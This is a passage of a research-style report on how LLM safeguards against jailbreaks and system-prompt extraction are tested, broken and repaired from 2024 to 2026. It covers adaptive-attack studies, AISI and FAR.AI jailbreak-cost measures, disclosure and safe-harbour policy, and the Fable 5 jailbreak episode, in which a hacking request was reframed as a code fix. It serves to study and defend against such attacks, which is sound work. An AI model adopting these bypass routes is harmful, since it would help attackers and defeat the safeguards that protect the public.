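| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Putting security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Blocking replies that contain text from the instructions | None in 500 |
| All of the above | None in 500 |

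A 25-round test would have missed all of these severe leaks. The two configurations that did not leak in three runs of 500 rounds both had an output filter, which is ordinary code that compares each reply with the developer's instructions. Even if an attacker persuades the model to reveal a secret, the filter still detects an exact match, whatever the attacker's wording.

However, the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches. A reply that encoded a secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Rando and colleagues warn about this overlap between defence and judge. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses encoded and reworded secrets, so their result shows only that the filter stops verbatim leaks.

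Deep and colleagues also ran all the other defences together without the output filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.30. No secret leaked word for word, a better result than any of those defences gave alone in the long runs. The researchers didn't measure how often the output filter blocked replies to honest users. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its tools. Their simplest advice is to keep secrets out of prompts.

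### One try or many

An output filter of this kind needs a list of what to block, which is impossible to write for most harmful answers. Later tests of less exact defences measured how much repeated attempts help attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, language models attacked agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time with their first message and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. If each try had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 14% of the time, so repetition alone could explain much of the increase.

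Overall scores also obscured weaknesses in specific scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how repeated attempts affect a defence. Their defence marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. The same model then separately checks its answer, which is replaced with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. They tested the defence on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt for each and then with an attacker who had ten tries. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests worded to look harmful.

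| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten tries | Harmless requests refused, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% / 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% / 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% / 25.6% |

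On Llama, spotlighting did about as well as the reminder in the static test, but it failed nearly twice as often as the reminder against repeated tries. The layered defence did best on both models, although its lead over the reminder on Llama could be due to chance.

Attackers gained much more from extra tries than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11. An attacker with ten tries succeeded on 41 without seeing the replies and on 48 when able to see them. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably not help much.

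The experiment also supports using layers that fail in different ways. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the reminder, because both rely on the model to follow an added instruction. With the two combined, 18.3% of static attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than with spotlighting alone. Adding the check on the answer reduced this to 9.7%. That check caused 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so using it alone might lead to fewer wrong refusals for honest users.

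Bayoumi and colleagues dropped an earlier design that saved effort by protecting only the prompts a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Shkolnikov's defence for agents lost less in adaptive testing, where the share of attacks it resisted fell from 94% to 87%. The adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios with ten tries each, and its margin of error runs from 70% to 95%, so the true drop could be much larger or zero. An attacker who could build a replica of the defence did no better than one who saw only its answers. Every successful attack changed only what the model wrote. None of 12 attempts to trigger an action worked, consistent with Shkolnikov's earlier proof that they would fail.

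In both studies, the designers tested their own defences on fairly small open models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers much more capable ones, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost never worked, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. Safeguards on leading models therefore now stop most static attacks, which makes static tests even less informative.

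### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. On the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new one. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

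Robustness to jailbreaks improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a related competition, and Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards.

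In 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. Because these results concern hacking, they can't show whether the 2025 improvement in biology continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a refusal rate can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak.

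Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute result was short because someone else had already found the attack. Expert hours also leave out work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a program to send thousands of prompts to one system. The testers may also have better access than real attackers. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. Outsiders would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, but once someone publishes it, others may be able to use it in minutes.

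Defences can also be measured by how much money it takes to break them. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The GPT-5.6 result may differ from AISI's quick successes because AISI tested before launch and OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported. Testers with different skills and access may also get very different results from the same model.

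### What a trustworthy test must state

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew, their budget and number of tries, the harm achieved, and how much the defence hinders honest users. Three of the 2026 tests were set up very differently on these points.

| Test | What the attacker could see | Most tries per target | What counted as success | Cost to honest users |
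|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and colleagues | The replies | 5,000 | Exact text from the developer's instructions | Not measured |
| Shkolnikov | From the answers alone to a replica of the defence | 10 | An answer that carried out the planted instruction | Answers about 4% worse |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | The replies and the grader's verdicts | 10 | An answer that a classifier judged harmful | 10 to 18 percentage points more wrong refusals |

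Attacks can succeed considerably more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence, and 95% of the time when given the paper and the code. Anyone testing a secret defence should therefore also report how it would perform if attackers learned how it works.

Evaluators should count people's time as well as computing in the attacker's budget, and report how the attacker used it. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search program 800 queries per test case, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that several searches in parallel would have used the remaining queries better. Two tests that allow the same number of tries may therefore differ greatly in how hard they test a defence.

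The report should also define the harm and give the grader's error rate. Shkolnikov's static result was 94% when a language model, checked against a person's ratings, judged whether the answer had obeyed the instruction. It was 85% when a program searched for the attacker's chosen word, because the word sometimes appeared in answers that correctly rejected the instruction. Grading errors matter more when the attacker can try repeatedly. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful and the attacker stops at the first "success", up to ten tries will produce a false success on almost 10% of targets. For jailbreaks, AISI adds that a model's compliance doesn't show that its information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

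Finally, the same version of the defence has to be tested on honest requests. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. The results also depend on which honest requests are used. Bayoumi and colleagues deliberately used harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones, so their refusal rates are much higher than they would be in a service's ordinary traffic.

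## Grading and repairing weaknesses after release, 2024 to 2026

Each attack that succeeds in a test keeps working until somebody fixes the weakness behind it. Testers first need permission to look for weaknesses and somewhere to report them. The company then has to judge how serious each weakness is, repair it and check that the repair holds. Software companies have had routines for this for decades. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, judge that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" by comparison.

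### Permission to test

In 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking, which ruled out most checks on whether the safeguards on their commercial assistants worked. Outside researchers who found a weakness by jailbreaking could not report it without admitting that they had broken the rules.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts that people were using for research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised, without warning or explanation. They proposed that companies voluntarily make two commitments:

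- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. In the United States, this mainly means giving up claims under laws against unauthorised computer access and against getting round technical protections.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend such people's accounts, and restores any that it suspends by mistake.

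In return, researchers report what they find promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and stop if they come across other people's private data.

A criminal could pretend to be a researcher to gain legal protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who exploited a flaw they found would not be protected. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, which a company has to decide on during testing, when a researcher's messages may look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that a company unwilling to share that decision offer an open appeals process. They also object to policies that let the company alone decide who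 is acting in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's did at the time.

The evidence that company rules deter research comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that these discussions left out people who gave up on such work, so nobody knows how many weaknesses went unreported.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. According to the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, and about 350 researchers signed an open letter in support. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop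 reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne had asked the department to clarify how that policy applies to AI. Researchers need protection from prosecution as well as from lawsuits, because a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors.

### Somewhere to report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may therefore have nowhere to report it, or may find only a form meant for stolen passwords and website bugs.

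*From bugs to bypasses*, written by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, explores how to adapt ordinary software security processes to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies suggested good practice for disclosure programmes, which receive reports of bypasses, and for bounty programmes, which also pay for them. They drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be a useful way to keep safeguards up to date after release.

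A bounty gives people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of posting or selling it, but it attracts reports only of what it pays for. Anthropic's bounties have concentrated on universal jailbreaks and hacking, so they give nobody a reason to look for harmless requests that the classifiers block. Researchers in content moderation left the same gap when they paid workers only to get offensive messages past a model.

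Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the reporter had accessed it (through a website or another company's product, for example), but most forms asked only for the model's name. One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, but there was little evidence that companies passed reports on to competitors, so a conscientious researcher had to fill in a separate form for each company.

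FLARE-AI is an attempt at a single form for reporting AI flaws. It has six required fields and asks further questions only where they are relevant. The reporter can then send the result to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. Its designers consulted 49 experts, mostly during the summer of 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They acknowledge that a central stream of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and the tool by default stores nothing on its own servers. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

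Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard of jailbreaking costs and so regularly has jailbreaks to report.

### Repairing a filter from one example

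Some repairs resemble ordinary software patches. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI combined conventional software flaws with an attack on the agent and could take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A jailbreak is harder to repair because no single line of code is wrong. The company can block the exact prompt in the report, but the attacker will change the wording. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from very few examples. Their best method has four steps:

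1. The company collects at least one successful jailbreak of each kind.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind.
3. The company retrains its input filter on the real examples, the imitations and a supply of harmless messages.
4. It sets the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless messages at about their previous rate.

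Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on three assistants. After the filter had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of those kinds fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions that the filter had not seen, such as those using a different code or fictional setting, it fell by 93.6%. The share of previously successful attacks that still worked was therefore about 16 times as large for altered attacks as for unaltered ones.

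Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the filter trained only on copies of the observed attacks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the observed attacks. The rules worked well against repeats but much less well against altered versions. Lists of known misspellings and synonyms had the same limitation in older classifiers.

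The filter appeared to do little harm to honest users. However, the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, so the filter might refuse more often when people write differently. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the repair method may design attacks that exploit it.

The speed of a repair matters as much as its quality. Suppose someone publishes a new universal jailbreak every 30 days and the company takes three days to notice each one and retrain the filter. A working jailbreak is then available 10% of the time, which is at the better end of the forecast Anthropic made for its 2025 classifiers. If new jailbreaks appear every week, the company has to notice and retrain within about 17 hours to stay at 10%.

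Whether 10% is acceptable depends on the harm. An attacker who needs help over two months will keep losing access, but one who needs a single answer can wait for the next gap. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid repair unsuitable as the only defence where one output could do great damage. Rapid repair also relies on noticing the first successful attack. Their experiment assumes that the company can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, which it couldn't do if it deleted conversations immediately.

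### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that its restrictions no longer held and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that the method had bypassed the model's own refusals, but the separate classifiers were still working. The security expert Bruce Schneier, however, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the guardrails against cyberattacks had lasted only days. People could disagree about whether anyone had jailbroken the model because they had no shared definition of a serious jailbreak.

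Researchers at Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says she was not paid. In a post that Willison quotes, she says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then worked by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

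On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order, an export control, also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison, who had set a program to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute, got the last reply less than five hours after the order arrived.

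The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls it "undefined". Still, officials had some reason to worry. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Anthropic had argued that Fable 5 was safe to release only because of its safeguards, and another company had got past them within three days. Officials couldn't tell from a single report whether the same trick would also unlock something much worse. Other motives may have played a part. In an Axios report cited by Willison, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix" so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

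Moussouris argued that the order harmed the people it was meant to protect. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and Moussouris thought that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at repairing code. This is a strong objection to calling the Amazon result an attack, but a weaker reason to ignore the result, because the classifiers failed to block some work that Anthropic had set them to block.

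Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the technique had gotten Fable 5 to do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit. An attacker could therefore already have used other models to do everything the Amazon report showed Fable 5 doing. These tests don't establish what the technique could have done with harder code, where Fable 5's extra ability would have mattered.

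Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair did very little to stop anyone from finding those particular flaws. Its main benefit would be to stop people from using the same technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, altered attacks got past the repaired filter more often than repeats did.

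According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so the government's testers apparently thought well of the safeguards that had prompted it.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the stricter classifier as one of the limitations added to address the government's concerns.

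### Scoring a jailbreak

Software security has a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, but in June 2026 nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July it published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

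| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models can do the same | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
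| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The total score determines which of five levels a jailbreak gets: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if the weakness will take a long time to repair or becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

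Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have been severe, because attackers couldn't have found it with any other tool. The same output today would represent zero capability gain, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, the scale would probably have placed it at or near the bottom. This might have helped in June by focusing the dispute between officials and the company on whether other models could do the same. But Anthropic had an interest in a scale that would rate the jailbreak as minor, because it considered the jailbreak minor and had just lost its best model for 19 days over it. The rules may still be right. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen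 other civil society groups objected that AI companies shouldn't "mark their own homework", and that objection applies to developers who assign severity scores to their own products.

Measuring against other tools can also hide a shared problem. Suppose five companies release models that are equally good at hacking and equally easy to jailbreak. Each company can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero, although attackers are much better off than before the models existed. One careless release would lower the score of similar jailbreaks in other models. The scale is a poor guide to how much danger the models pose together, but it is reasonable for deciding which report a company should deal with first, since repairing one of five identical weaknesses achieves little.

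A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once someone posts it. A company that puts off a repair because of a low score may therefore have to catch up within hours. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out that even deciding which flaws people should report involves judgements about acceptable behaviour that others may dispute, and scoring the flaws involves more of these judgements. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect.

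Anthropic promises to start temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity level. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Checking the person and keeping the records

Honest and malicious users may send identical hacking requests, just as they may with biology. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited and debugging is benign. Breaking into a network is high-risk dual use, because the network's owner may have hired a security firm to do it. Anthropic blocks most high-risk dual-use requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be trustworthy.

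Anthropic uses vetted access for Mythos 5. This spares approved users many false positives, but the company has to investigate applicants, and small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large firms do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made similar complaints in 2024 about researcher access programmes, where applicants with contacts inside a company seemed to do better and some applicants heard nothing back. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal an approved account or bribe someone who has one.

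In the June suspension, an order against some users ended up applying to all of them because the company knew too little about who its users were. But checking everyone's identity and nationality would exclude people without the right documents and end anonymous use, a heavy burden on the many people who only want help with homework or email.

Monitoring is used to find misuse after it happens, and it can supply the first example for a repair like Peng and colleagues'. But Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic, which reduces privacy for all users, including the great majority who never attempt a jailbreak. The stored conversations could contain medical questions or a company's unpublished code, so they need protection from thieves and curious employees. A shorter retention period would reduce the exposure but give investigators less time to notice an attack spread over several weeks.

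### Holding models back

In November 2026 Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in the announcement that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The decision delayed some launches. Anthropic had also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

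Johnson's article combines this pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the training delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that existing models remained available. The pause on releases has no such timetable because it depends on the classifiers.

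*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from an AI system depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This implies that a developer should hold a model back if it can't yet repair its filters fast enough. A jailbreak does no public harm while the public can't use the model, and testers get more time to find it first. However, the delay deprives customers who would have used the model well, and it puts the company at a disadvantage if competitors release theirs anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the pause amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, and that its shares rose on the news.

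Amodei described the standard for the classifiers only in general terms. Unless the company publishes their miss rate and false positive rate, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it ends the pause because the classifiers have improved or because it is under too much pressure to keep waiting.
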